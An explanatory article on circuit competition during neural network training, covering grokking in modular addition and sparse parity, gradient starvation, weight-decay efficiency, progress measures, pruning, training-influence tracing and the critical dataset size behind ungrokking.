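# Circuit competition during neural network training and which mechanisms win

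## What does it mean for circuits to compete inside a network?

In circuit competition, different mechanisms inside one neural network strengthen or weaken during training until one of them, or a mixture, determines the output. Each mechanism can give the right answers on the training data, but the outcome matters because they may disagree on other inputs. For example, a network that has stored a table of sums and a network that can add give the same answers for every sum in the table, but may give different answers for other sums.

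### Training in outline

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Small research models have a few thousand weights, and large language models have many billions. When a task has a fixed list of possible answers, the network computes a score, called a logit, for each answer. The softmax formula converts these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

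Training starts from random weights. The loss measures how badly the network does on the training data. For such tasks it is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, averaged over the training examples. At each step of gradient descent, the computer works out the gradient, which is how much the loss would change for a small change in each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Many runs add weight decay, a penalty based on the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The penalty steadily shrinks the weights, so a weight that does little to lower the cross-entropy drifts towards zero.

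Researchers test networks on held-out data, which are examples kept out of training. These tests can expose a network that has only memorized its training examples, but the held-out data come from the same source as the training data, so they can reveal only so much. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) recalls Hans, a horse famous in 1904 for tapping out answers to arithmetic questions, who was reading signals that his trainer gave without realizing it. More questions from the same trainer would not have revealed this. A question asked with the trainer out of sight would have been an off-distribution input, meaning a kind of input that appears rarely or never in the training data.

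A circuit is a part of a network's computation that gets from input to output in one identifiable way. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, use the word only for mechanisms that run all the way from input to logits, so each circuit could in principle do the whole task alone. A memorising circuit fits the training examples one by one and fails on new ones, while a generalising circuit computes the underlying rule. A shortcut circuit relies on a cue that matches the right answer on most training data but not everywhere.

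### Grokking

Much of the evidence on circuit competition comes from an odd result in very small models, which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking*. They trained networks on a random part of the table for a mathematical operation and tested them on the remaining cells. One operation was modular addition, written a + b mod p, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by p. On a clock, p is 12, so five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock; with p = 113, 100 + 50 gives 37. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 is one more than 4. They were transformers, the design behind language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights.

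Their best-known learning curve comes from division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. Leaving zero aside, this is subtraction modulo 96 with the symbols renamed, so it is closely related to modular addition. The network reached close to perfect accuracy on the training half in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only at close to 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this grokking, meaning that a network comes to perform well on held-out data long after it has fitted the training data. They chose the settings for this run to show how late the improvement can come. They used no weight decay and trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight.

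In the standard reference on modular addition, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs for p = 113. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to nearly 100%.

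The delay depends heavily on the set-up. In a task on permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the table as training data, Power and colleagues found that removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, training and held-out accuracy rise more nearly together. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained over a thousand tiny networks on a different toy task and found that the outcome also depended on weight decay. With too little, the network never stops memorising. With more it groks, with more still it generalises from the start, and with too much it learns nothing.

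Circuit competition most naturally means that a memorising circuit forms quickly and a generalising circuit later takes over from it. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) describes a rival hypothesis that would involve no competition, in which a network that already fits its data drifts at random among equally good solutions until it happens on one that generalises. The survey also cites evidence against this hypothesis from experiments on another toy problem, where no starting point or training path turned out to be lucky and a hidden measure of progress improved continuously. Nanda and colleagues saw something similar in modular addition. Between roughly epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the generalising mechanism, a method based on trigonometry, grew gradually while the loss on held-out pairs stayed flat. The sudden jump in accuracy came afterwards, as the memorising parts shrank.

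### How one circuit affects another

Circuits compete in the sense that the growth of one changes the gradients acting on another, through the error left to correct, the penalty on weights and the parts they share. Gradient descent does not track circuits; it adjusts each weight according to that weight's own effect on the loss. A circuit grows when slightly larger weights in it would lower the loss, and shrinks otherwise. Nanda and colleagues speculate that a freshly initialised network already contains rough fragments of many circuits, and that the gradients on useless fragments average out to zero while those on useful ones add up over time.

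Once one circuit fits the data, little error is left to train the others. We can see this in a simple model adapted from a simulation by Varma and colleagues. A memoriser and a generaliser add their logits to give the correct answer a total logit of z, while the other 112 possible answers have logit 0. The probability of the correct answer is e^z / (e^z + 112), and the gradient on the strength of either circuit has size 1 minus that probability.

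| Total logit z | Probability of right answer | Loss | Size of gradient on each circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 4.7 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 15 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |

At the start the gradient is 1 − 1/113, about 0.99. Suppose the memoriser then reaches logit 10 by itself while the generaliser has barely begun to grow. The gradient on the generaliser falls to about 0.005, roughly 200 times smaller, although the generaliser itself has not changed. The gradient on the memoriser falls by the same factor, but the memoriser has already grown, so the effect favours whichever circuit grew first, regardless of which is better.

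The slower circuit receives little gradient, but it keeps learning. Nanda and colleagues point out that cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, because a network that gets everything right can always lower its loss by becoming more confident. In exact arithmetic, some gradient therefore always remains.

Computers, however, round numbers. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, show that standard software rounds the gradient on the right answer's logit to zero once that logit is far enough ahead of the rest. In the 113-answer example, this happens at a logit of about 21 in 32-bit arithmetic and just over 10 in the coarser bf16 format. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, had found that this rounding can prevent grokking. Without weight decay, their networks fitted 40% of the modular addition table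 but stayed at chance on the rest. Replacing the softmax with a function less prone to rounding errors made the same networks grok, still without weight decay. This may help explain why Power and colleagues saw grokking with no weight decay, while the networks of Nanda and colleagues never grokked without some form of regularisation (weight decay or another technique against overfitting).

The 200-fold drop also applies to plain gradient descent. Most grokking experiments use some version of Adam, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. According to the analysis by Barron and colleagues, Adam's steps stay close to full size until gradients become as small as a constant in the algorithm, typically 0.00000001, which is far below 0.005. Keeping the steps large doesn't necessarily end starvation, because they may not point in a useful direction. Prieto and colleagues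 found that after the training data are fitted, updates mostly scale up the logits the network already produces, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction.

Starvation also appears outside arithmetic. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which coined the term "gradient starvation", analyses a class of examples that all contain one feature while only a fraction contain a second. It proves that the network learns the second feature more slowly because it is rarer. Pezeshki and colleagues train a network to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line separates the groups, the network uses both coordinates and draws a curved boundary. When the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line can just separate them, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a switch to Adam all failed to restore the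 curved boundary, so starvation in this example was more than a temporary delay.

Weight decay favours the circuit that needs smaller weights to produce the same logit, regardless of which circuit formed first. Varma and colleagues call this circuit more efficient. In the 113-answer model, the cross-entropy depends only on the sum of the two circuits' logits, so moving one unit of logit from the memoriser to the generaliser doesn't change the fit to the training data. It does change the weight penalty if one circuit is more efficient than the other. Gradient descent can therefore lower the total loss by shifting strength to the more efficient circuit, long after the training data have stopped contributing much error.

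This means a circuit that forms later can overtake an established one, and the measurements are consistent with this. In the networks of Nanda and colleagues, the sum of squared weights fell smoothly while the generalising circuit formed, then sharply as the memorising parts disappeared. But a penalty on weights cannot fully explain grokking, because in the runs that Prieto and colleagues made without weight decay, the weight norm rose substantially while the networks generalised.

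Circuits in a network share layers and often neurons, so an update that improves one circuit can damage or improve another. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) derives this interaction exactly for a simplified kind of network, in which gates chosen by the researchers switch pathways on and off and everything else is linear. In such a network, the gradient on a weight is a sum with one term for each pathway that runs through it. Each term contains the error that remains after all pathways active on the same inputs have contributed to the output. A weight shared by many pathways therefore has more terms in its gradient and learns faster.

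In their main example, each of seven inputs can connect to each of seven outputs, giving 49 possible routes, of which training covers 28. All 28 pass through one shared middle layer, while the weights attached to any single input serve only four. The middle layer's weights grew about 2.6 times as large as the others, and the network handled the 21 untrained routes perfectly. Sharing made the pathways help one another here, but it can also do harm. Varma and colleagues list interference between circuits, and limited room in narrow parts of a network, among the constraints their account leaves out.

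### What can become of the losing circuit

A circuit that loses control of the output may end up in one of three states. If it is *eliminated*, it stops contributing and leaves nothing usable in the weights. If it *coexists* with the winner, it still adds to the logits, though the winner usually outweighs it. If it is *reversibly suppressed*, it has no visible effect under present conditions but returns after further training or on a different kind of input. Circuits in the last two states are leftover circuits.

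In theory, one circuit can eliminate the others, or several can coexist. Varma and colleagues proved this for circuits that produce identical logits on the training data. The outcome depends on how steeply a circuit's output grows when all its weights grow together. If doubling the weights multiplies the output by four or more, each further unit of logit adds no more to the weight penalty than the last, and at the lowest loss only the circuit that needs the smallest weight norm for a given logit remains. If doubling the weights multiplies the output by less than four, each further unit adds more to the penalty than the last, and every circuit remains active. With the values from their simulation, where the memoriser needs twice the norm of the generaliser for the same logit, their formula gives the memoriser one eighth of the generaliser's strength.

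A remnant of that size would not show up in held-out accuracy. On a new input, the memoriser adds its logit to a wrong answer and the generaliser adds eight times as much to the right one, so the network answers correctly every time. Coexistence lowers accuracy only when the two circuits are closely matched. Varma and colleagues looked for such cases in 200 training runs on modular addition, and at least six ended with intermediate accuracy on held-out pairs.

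A network that generalises can also switch to memorising. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned modular addition and trained them further on a small enough part of the same table, and accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to nearly zero. Pearce and colleagues found settings under which a network starts to generalise, switches to memorising and then switches back. Neither result shows whether an old circuit returned. Varma and colleagues had first trained their networks on the complete table, so the memorising circuit that took over may have been new. Finding out whether a circuit is old or new requires looking inside the network.

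## How can researchers see which circuit is in control?

Accuracy measures only whether the top-scoring answer is right, so it can hide a large change in how the network reaches its answers. Suppose that in the 113-answer model, on a new pair of numbers, the memoriser adds 10 to the logit of a wrong answer while the generaliser adds 2 to the logit of the right one. The network answers wrongly, and it still does when the generaliser's contribution has grown to 5 or 9. The answer changes only when the generaliser's contribution exceeds the memoriser's. If the balance is similar for most new pairs, held-out accuracy stays near zero through almost all of the generaliser's growth and then jumps.

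Partial accuracy can also mislead by suggesting that a network has begun to generalise when it has only memorised. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained a two-layer transformer on modular addition and found above-chance accuracy on held-out pairs before grokking. The level matched the share of held-out pairs that appeared in the training data in reverse order. A network that has memorised the answer to 5 + 8 and ignores the order of the numbers can also answer 8 + 5. On division, where order matters, accuracy before grokking was near zero. The early correct answers on addition therefore seem to come from memorised sums applied in either order, and are not evidence that the network had partly learned a method for adding.

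Several algorithms can add every possible pair of numbers correctly, so even perfect accuracy doesn't show which one a network uses. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at the network's weights and the intermediate values it computes.

### The trigonometric algorithm

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their one-layer transformer performs addition modulo 113. The network reads two numbers followed by an equals sign. An embedding turns each number into a list of 128 values, four attention heads combine information about the two numbers, a layer of 512 neurons processes the result, and an output matrix produces the 113 logits.

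The trained network adds by rotation, as a clock does. It represents the number a by the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. As a runs from 0 to 112, the angle goes round the circle k times. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and full turns drop out just as multiples of 113 do. The calculation has four steps:

1. The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
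2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values and combine the products, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output matrix computes cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. The output matrix adds up the results for several frequencies, so the logit for c is roughly Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), where αₖ is the weight given to frequency k.

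A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113. For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37, which makes a + b − c exactly 113. A single frequency would separate this answer poorly from some wrong ones. At k = 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, but at k = 35 it scores −0.990. The network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, 37 would score 5 in total and 45 would score about 1.4. Four more runs with other seeds each used three or four key frequencies, which differed from run to run.

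Evidence that a particular circuit is in control varies in strength. A correlation shows that some pattern in the network accompanies good performance. A sufficiency test shows that one part can do the task without the rest, and a necessity test shows that the network fails when that part is removed.

Nanda and colleagues had both correlational evidence and evidence from ablations. A weighted sum of cosines at the five key frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits, and 433 of the 512 neurons each largely followed a single frequency. These are correlations, and a network could contain such patterns while making little use of them. The ablations gave stronger evidence. When the researchers deleted everything in the logits except the key-frequency components, the loss fell by 70%. These components were therefore sufficient, and the rest of the network was still adding a little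 noise at the end of training. The researchers then removed from the neurons' output the ten directions that carry the key frequencies, a sine and a cosine for each. The loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.7 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability. The network therefore depended on these directions and had no working substitute.

Similar networks can use a different formula. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method above the Clock algorithm and describes an alternative, the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two embedded numbers and then doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) derives the Pizza logit for c at one frequency as |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)). The second factor is the same as in the Clock algorithm, so both methods favour the right answer. The first factor makes the Pizza logit small when a and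 b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, whereas the Clock logit doesn't depend on a − b. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two by checking how the logits vary with a − b, even if both networks answer every question correctly.

### Measuring progress before accuracy changes

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the finished algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present in each copy of the network saved during training. For each copy, they computed the logits for all 12,769 pairs and used a Fourier transform to rewrite them as a sum of waves in a and b. They then calculated two losses, which they call progress measures.

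Restricted loss is the loss when only a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies are kept. It falls as the generalising circuit becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only those waves are removed. The contribution of memorised answers should be spread over all the waves rather than concentrated at a few frequencies, so most of it should survive the removal. Excluded loss is therefore low while the network relies on memorisation, and rises as it comes to rely on the trigonometric algorithm.

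The two measures divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, training loss and held-out loss both stayed flat, but excluded loss rose, which shows that the network was increasingly using trigonometry to fit the same training pairs. Copies of the network restricted to the key frequencies also reached high accuracy before the full network did. The generalising circuit could already answer new pairs, but the memorising components still outweighed it in the full network's output.

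During cleanup, as held-out accuracy jumped, the embedding and output weights became much more concentrated on a few frequencies, as one would expect if weight decay was removing the memorising components. All five seeds went through the same phases. Memorisation ended at around epoch 1,400 in every run, but the later phases varied in timing.

The measures can also distinguish a network whose good circuit is always outweighed from one that has no such circuit. Neither network generalises, so their held-out accuracy looks the same. In a run without weight decay, Nanda and colleagues found that excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the trigonometric circuit had not formed.

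Restricted and excluded loss can be calculated only after training, because researchers identify the key frequencies from the finished network. These measures show that the circuit was growing, but Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when accuracy would jump.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, looked for hidden progress without assuming which frequencies would win. They fitted a new output layer to the values computed by a network's hidden layer, using only the training pairs, and tested it on held-out pairs. They kept this new layer separate from the network, so it didn't affect training. They used 20 runs on addition modulo 31, with an optimiser that moves the weights by a fixed distance at each step, however small the gradient. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, the training loss varied by less than 8% in each run and every training pair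 stayed correct, while the network's held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. The refitted output layer reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs over 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did.

This result supports Nanda and colleagues' account that useful structure builds up before it shows in the network's answers. The hidden layer already held enough information to answer new pairs, which is evidence of sufficiency in a limited sense. The test cannot show that the network was using this information, and the network's answers suggest that for thousands of updates it mostly was not.

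Hidden progress may be much harder to detect on other tasks. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained networks to tell whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity, and adapted restricted loss to this rule. In the four runs they examined, held-out accuracy stayed near chance for at least 5,000 epochs, but restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before ordinary held-out loss.

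A different experiment suggested that the network had changed well before restricted loss moved. Lin and Wang raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded when the network eventually generalised. Early in training, the size of the change had no consistent effect on the timing. Later, larger increases made the network generalise sooner, and larger decreases made it generalise later. This pattern appeared roughly 4,000 epochs before held-out accuracy passed 90%. The experiment doesn't identify which parts of the network were responsible. The generalising circuit may have formed late and quickly, or an early version may have existed in a form that restricted loss doesn't detect.

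A signal can also appear before grokking without causing it. The first version of *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) called one such signal, synchronisation, a causal precursor. The revised version withdraws the claim because the supporting experiment changed weight decay rather than synchronisation itself. To test whether grokking depends on a proposed cause, an experiment has to change that cause while keeping other influences as constant as possible.

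### Separating subnetworks by pruning

Researchers can also look for the part that controls a network's answers before they know which algorithm the network uses. Merrill and colleagues did this for sparse parity. Each input is a row of 40 values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them. The three positions are the same for every input, and the network has to learn them from 1,000 training examples. The researchers trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, using weight decay and five random seeds. It grokked, reaching perfect accuracy on held-out examples.

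At each stage of training, Merrill and colleagues ranked the neurons by the size of their incoming weights. They then found the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that reproduced every prediction of the full network on the inputs they checked. They call this group the active subnetwork. While the network was memorising, the active subnetwork was dense, containing a large share of the neurons. It shrank by orders of magnitude at the transition, ending with six neurons in three runs and eight in two.

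We can guess from these numbers what the neurons compute. Three values of +1 or −1 have eight possible combinations, so a network can solve the task with eight neurons, one for each combination. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a six-neuron solution by hand. They speculate that the trained networks use variants of these two designs, but they did not reverse-engineer the weights to check. A four-neuron solution also exists, but none of the runs found it.

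After identifying the final small group, the researchers traced its neurons back through training. They compared the group's average weight norm with that of all the other neurons and with that of a random group of the same size. The averages were similar until shortly before the transition, when the final group's norm grew rapidly while the other neurons slowly decayed. The contrast is even clearer in individual neurons. Those that dominated during memorisation grew slightly before grokking and then died away, while those in the final group had been almost inactive.

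After the transition, the small group alone was enough to match the full network's predictions on the test set. The remaining neurons on their own agreed with the full network less after the transition than they had before it, which is some evidence that the full network needed the small group. Merrill and colleagues believe that the growth in norm caused the change of control, but they did not test this, for instance by holding the small group's weights at a fixed size and checking whether grokking still occurred.

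The timing seems to differ from modular addition, where the generalising circuit grew for thousands of epochs before the jump. But the norm of a neuron's weights is a coarser measure than restricted loss, because the weights could turn towards the three relevant positions without their norm growing.

The two generalising circuits are also sparse in different senses. The trigonometric circuit uses few frequencies but most of the neurons, whereas the parity circuit uses few neurons. Researchers therefore can't rely on a small active subnetwork as a general sign that a circuit has learned the rule. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) showed this within a single task, addition modulo 31, in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. Their networks had 256 neurons in the measured layer, and they used the sizes of the outgoing weights to estimate how many took part. With ordinary training, participation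 was nearly even across the layer when the network first fitted its training data, and fell to the equivalent of about 154 neurons by the end. This resembles the shrinking that Merrill and colleagues saw.

Sager and colleagues then rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in the layer received a learning signal of the same size. The networks still grokked and still used the trigonometric algorithm, but the equivalent of 254 neurons now took part. Held-out accuracy was 97.6%, compared with 99.8% under ordinary training. The networks could therefore generalise without sparsification, although the two occurred together in ordinary training.

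### Tracing answers back through training

Ablation and pruning examine one saved copy of a network at a time. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, developed a method that instead follows how each training step changed the final answer. Each weight's movement at a step comes partly from the gradients of particular training examples and partly from weight decay. Multiplying each part by the sensitivity of the output to that weight gives its effect on the output. Added over the whole run, these effects account for the network's final logits:

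final output = initial output + total effect of training examples + total effect of weight decay

The totals can be split by training step, layer or training example. The output's sensitivity changes within a single step, so the method averages it over several points between the old and new weights. For a transformer trained on modular addition, the reconstruction matched 75% of the model's predictions with 10 points per step and all of them with 100.

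That transformer had one layer and learned addition modulo 113 from 4,000 pairs. It fitted the training data almost perfectly by about step 800 and reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs at step 1,939, when Eichin and colleagues stopped training. Their findings broadly agreed with the earlier phases. During memorisation, most of the influence came from the decoder, the final layer that produces the logits. The attention layer and the first layer of neurons then became more influential, which the researchers interpret as a generalising circuit forming in the middle of the network. At the same time, the influence of training examples on one another's answers began to repeat in cycles as their sums increased, as expected from a method based on rotation.

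Accounts of the last phase differ. Nanda and colleagues describe it as cleanup, in which the memorising components shrink and reveal a circuit that is already complete. Eichin and colleagues find that the embedding and decoder also adjust during this phase to fit the computation in the middle layers, while the relative influence of weight decay increases. On this view, the middle of the circuit forms first, and accuracy jumps when the layers on either side adapt to it.

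Eichin and colleagues transplanted layers between networks. They put the attention layer and first layer of neurons from a fully trained network into one whose other weights were random. This network generalised within 200 training steps and skipped the usual memorisation phase. Transplanting the attention layer alone had a similar effect. They also put the outer layers (the embedding, the decoder and the second layer of neurons) from the trained network into copies saved earlier in training. This improved accuracy by over 15%, while other combinations of layers made it worse.

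The transplants are better causal evidence than the influence totals, which Eichin and colleagues describe as statistical. The transplants show that finished middle layers are enough to make learning fast, and that unfinished middle layers already work better with the final outer layers. Neither result rules out cleanup. The final outer layers might help because they fit the middle layers better, because they contain less memorised material, or both. This run also ended as soon as accuracy reached 100%, whereas in the networks of Nanda and colleagues, cleanup continued for several thousand epochs after accuracy first began to jump. The two accounts are compatible if weight decay removes memorised material from the outer layers while the gradients fit those layers to the generalising circuit.

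### Where a clean decomposition is possible

Restricted and excluded loss need a formula that separates the generalising circuit's contribution from everything else. For modular addition, researchers found the formula by reverse-engineering a trained network. For the odd-and-even task, Lin and Wang could write it down directly because the correct answers form a checkerboard over all possible inputs. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took extensive manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task. No such formula is known for recognising a word's meaning or judging an argument, so researchers cannot divide a language model's logits into a part that follows the rule and a remainder.

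Even when researchers completely understand a task, they can misidentify how a network performs it, since a formula can fit the network's behaviour closely without being the one it computes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how one group explained networks trained to combine permutations with a general algorithm that also covered modular addition. Other researchers then reverse-engineered networks trained in the same way and found a different mechanism.

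Researchers can prune a network, refit its output layer or trace influence without knowing the algorithm it uses, but these methods reveal less about what a circuit does. Eichin and colleagues applied a reduced version of their method to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, using 37 copies saved during its training. Up to about step 60,000, most of the improvement came from the model's layers of neurons, and after that the attention layers contributed more. The analysis located the learning in broad parts of the model but could not show whether those parts contained rival mechanisms or which mechanism determined a given answer.

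## Why does a generalising circuit overtake a memorising one?

A memorising circuit has usually removed most of the training error by the time a generalising circuit begins to matter. The generalising circuit therefore needs an advantage that persists when little error is left. Varma and colleagues' efficiency theory, the best-tested explanation, holds that this advantage is a smaller weight penalty for the same logits. Other theories explain the delay before generalisation differently, and some don't involve competing circuits.

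### Learning from more examples

An early argument was that general circuits win because more examples train them. Suppose a network has to memorise two examples. It could use one attention head for each, which recognises the input and produces the matching answer, or a single head for both. Each separate head learns from one example, while the shared head learns from two. Similarly, in a table of several thousand sums, every example trains a circuit that adds. Weight decay and updates from unrelated examples gradually damage all circuits, and a circuit that serves more examples recovers faster. On this view, small circuits merge into more general ones until one covers the whole table.

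The argument fits Saxe and colleagues' finding that weights shared by many pathways are learned faster. On its own, though, it implies that the generalising circuit should lead from the start. To explain why that circuit overtakes only later, we must also assume that general circuits are harder to form.

Gradient starvation is a more serious objection. Once the memorising circuit assigns high probability to the correct answers, every circuit receives little gradient, no matter how many examples it helps to predict. The number of examples can therefore matter only if something keeps the memorising circuit from assigning such high probabilities.

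It is also unclear how small circuits could merge. Changing one algorithm into another in small steps may mean passing through versions that work worse than either. A network can avoid this if it contains two complete circuits whose outputs are added together, because training can then strengthen one while weakening the other. But then the general circuit replaces the small ones rather than forming from them.

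The argument also predicts the wrong outcome for small training sets. In a set of 500 sums, every example still trains the generalising circuit and only one trains each stored answer, so the generalising circuit should keep its advantage. Yet networks that have learned modular addition go back to memorising if they continue training on few enough sums, so whatever decides which circuit wins has to depend on the amount of data.

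### Efficiency and the weight penalty

Varma and colleagues write the total loss as

total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) × P²

where P is the parameter norm and α is the strength of weight decay. Once every training answer is right, larger logits still lower the cross-entropy, but they normally require larger weights, which raise the penalty. Training settles where the two effects balance, which leaves an efficient circuit stronger than an inefficient one. Weight decay also keeps the memorising circuit short of complete certainty, which leaves some error for other circuits to reduce.

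In this theory, grokking requires three conditions. The task must allow both a memorising circuit and a generalising one, the generalising circuit must be more efficient, and it must form more slowly. If all three hold, the memorising circuit fits the data first and the generalising circuit later takes over.

Varma and colleagues used the simulation behind the earlier 113-answer model to test whether these conditions are enough. Its memoriser and generaliser are fixed lookup tables, and gradient descent can change only how strongly each table contributes to the logits.

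Making each table's strength the product of two numbers, the first of which starts at zero, gives control over the speed of learning. The gradient on each number is proportional to the other, so the product initially grows in proportion to the square of the second number. With the second number starting at 0.005 for the generaliser and 1 for the memoriser, the generaliser's strength grows 40,000 times more slowly at first.

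| Simulation | Norm per unit of logit (generaliser / memoriser) | Second number at start (generaliser / memoriser) | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 1 / 2 | 0.005 / 1 | Falls long after training loss |
| Generaliser less efficient | 4 / 2 | 0.005 / 1 | Stays high |
| Equal learning speed | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 | Falls with training loss |

With all three conditions in place, the generaliser began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then took over from the memoriser, while the total norm fell. When the generaliser was less efficient, it never grew. When both tables learned at the same speed, the network generalised without a delay. The simulation shows that these conditions can produce grokking, but it was built to satisfy them, so it does not show whether real networks do.

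### The critical dataset size

The simulation assumes that the generalising circuit is more efficient. To explain why it would be, Varma and colleagues consider adding one example to the training set. If a circuit already answers the new example correctly, its weights can stay as they are. Otherwise, it needs extra weight to fit the example. A generalising circuit computes the rule, so it already answers every new example correctly, and its efficiency should not depend on the size of the training set. A memorising circuit nearly always needs extra weight for a new example, so its efficiency should fall as the training set grows.

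We can put this into a simple formula, although Varma and colleagues do not give one. Suppose that storing one answer at a certain logit takes a squared norm of m, in weights that do nothing else. Storing D answers then takes a squared norm of D × m. Suppose that the rule takes a squared norm of g at the same logit, whatever the value of D. The two circuits are equally efficient when D × m = g, so

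critical dataset size = g / m

If the rule needs as much squared norm as 1,500 stored answers, the critical dataset size is 1,500. Memorising needs less squared norm than the rule below that size and more above it. A real memorising circuit probably reuses some weights for several answers, so its squared norm may not grow in exact proportion to the dataset size D. The argument still holds as long as that norm eventually exceeds the rule's as D grows. On a task with very few possible inputs, this may never happen, even if the network trains on all of them.

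The strength of weight decay, α, does not appear in the formula, because it multiplies the penalty on both circuits equally. Stronger weight decay may change how long grokking takes, but under the theory, it should not change which circuit is more efficient.

Varma and colleagues derived two further predictions. The first, which they call ungrokking, is that a network that has already generalised should return to memorising if it continues training on a dataset well below the critical size. The second, semi-grokking, is that the two circuits might end up in balance near the critical size, so that held-out accuracy rises late but only partway. Semi-grokking is a possibility rather than a firm prediction, because the theory also allows one circuit to win outright at that size.

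### Tests on modular addition

The main tests used one-layer transformers and addition modulo 113. Varma and colleagues measured memorising alone by giving the training pairs random answers, which left no rule to learn. They measured generalising alone by training on large parts of the real addition table and checking that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the trigonometric algorithm. They varied the seed, the weight decay and the amount of data. As the training set grew, memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logit, while the norm that generalising networks needed stayed the same.

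This directly supports the theory's central assumption, with two qualifications. Efficiency varied widely between seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks did better than some generalising ones. Using random answers may also make memorising real sums look less efficient than it is, because a network can't then store a pair and its reverse as a single fact.

In one set of ungrokking runs, the researchers continued training networks that had learned the complete table on only 390 to 1,494 of its pairs, or about 3 to 12%. Accuracy on the remaining pairs was high for the larger subsets and near zero for the smaller ones, with a sharp transition between them, while accuracy on the training pairs stayed at 100%. The networks below the transition forgot the rule even though they were trained on no new examples, which distinguishes ungrokking from the usual kind of forgetting, in which training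 on a new task damages performance on an old one.

Varma and colleagues found that the transition came at almost the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay they tried. This is probably the most telling result, because if weight decay just encouraged generalisation, stronger weight decay should have preserved the rule on smaller training sets. They also found ungrokking on nine other tasks involving modular arithmetic or permutations, and on most of them the transition was again independent of weight decay.

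The evidence for semi-grokking is thinner. Varma and colleagues looked for it in 200 runs, with ten seeds for each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. At least six runs ended with intermediate accuracy, one of which reached 83%. Many others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of epochs and then generalised completely. In one run with 1,532 pairs, held-out accuracy reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100% as the parameter norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suggest that training had found a more efficient generalising circuit. They also expect that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalised fully with more time, so intermediate accuracy may often be temporary.

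These runs also show that a task does not have one fixed critical dataset size. A network needed about 2,000 pairs to reach roughly 70% accuracy when it started from random weights, but only 800 to 1,000 when it started from weights that already implemented the rule. The networks that started from the rule also reached a lower training loss, so the random starts had not led to the best available solution. Varma and colleagues accept that the critical dataset size is an oversimplified concept, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

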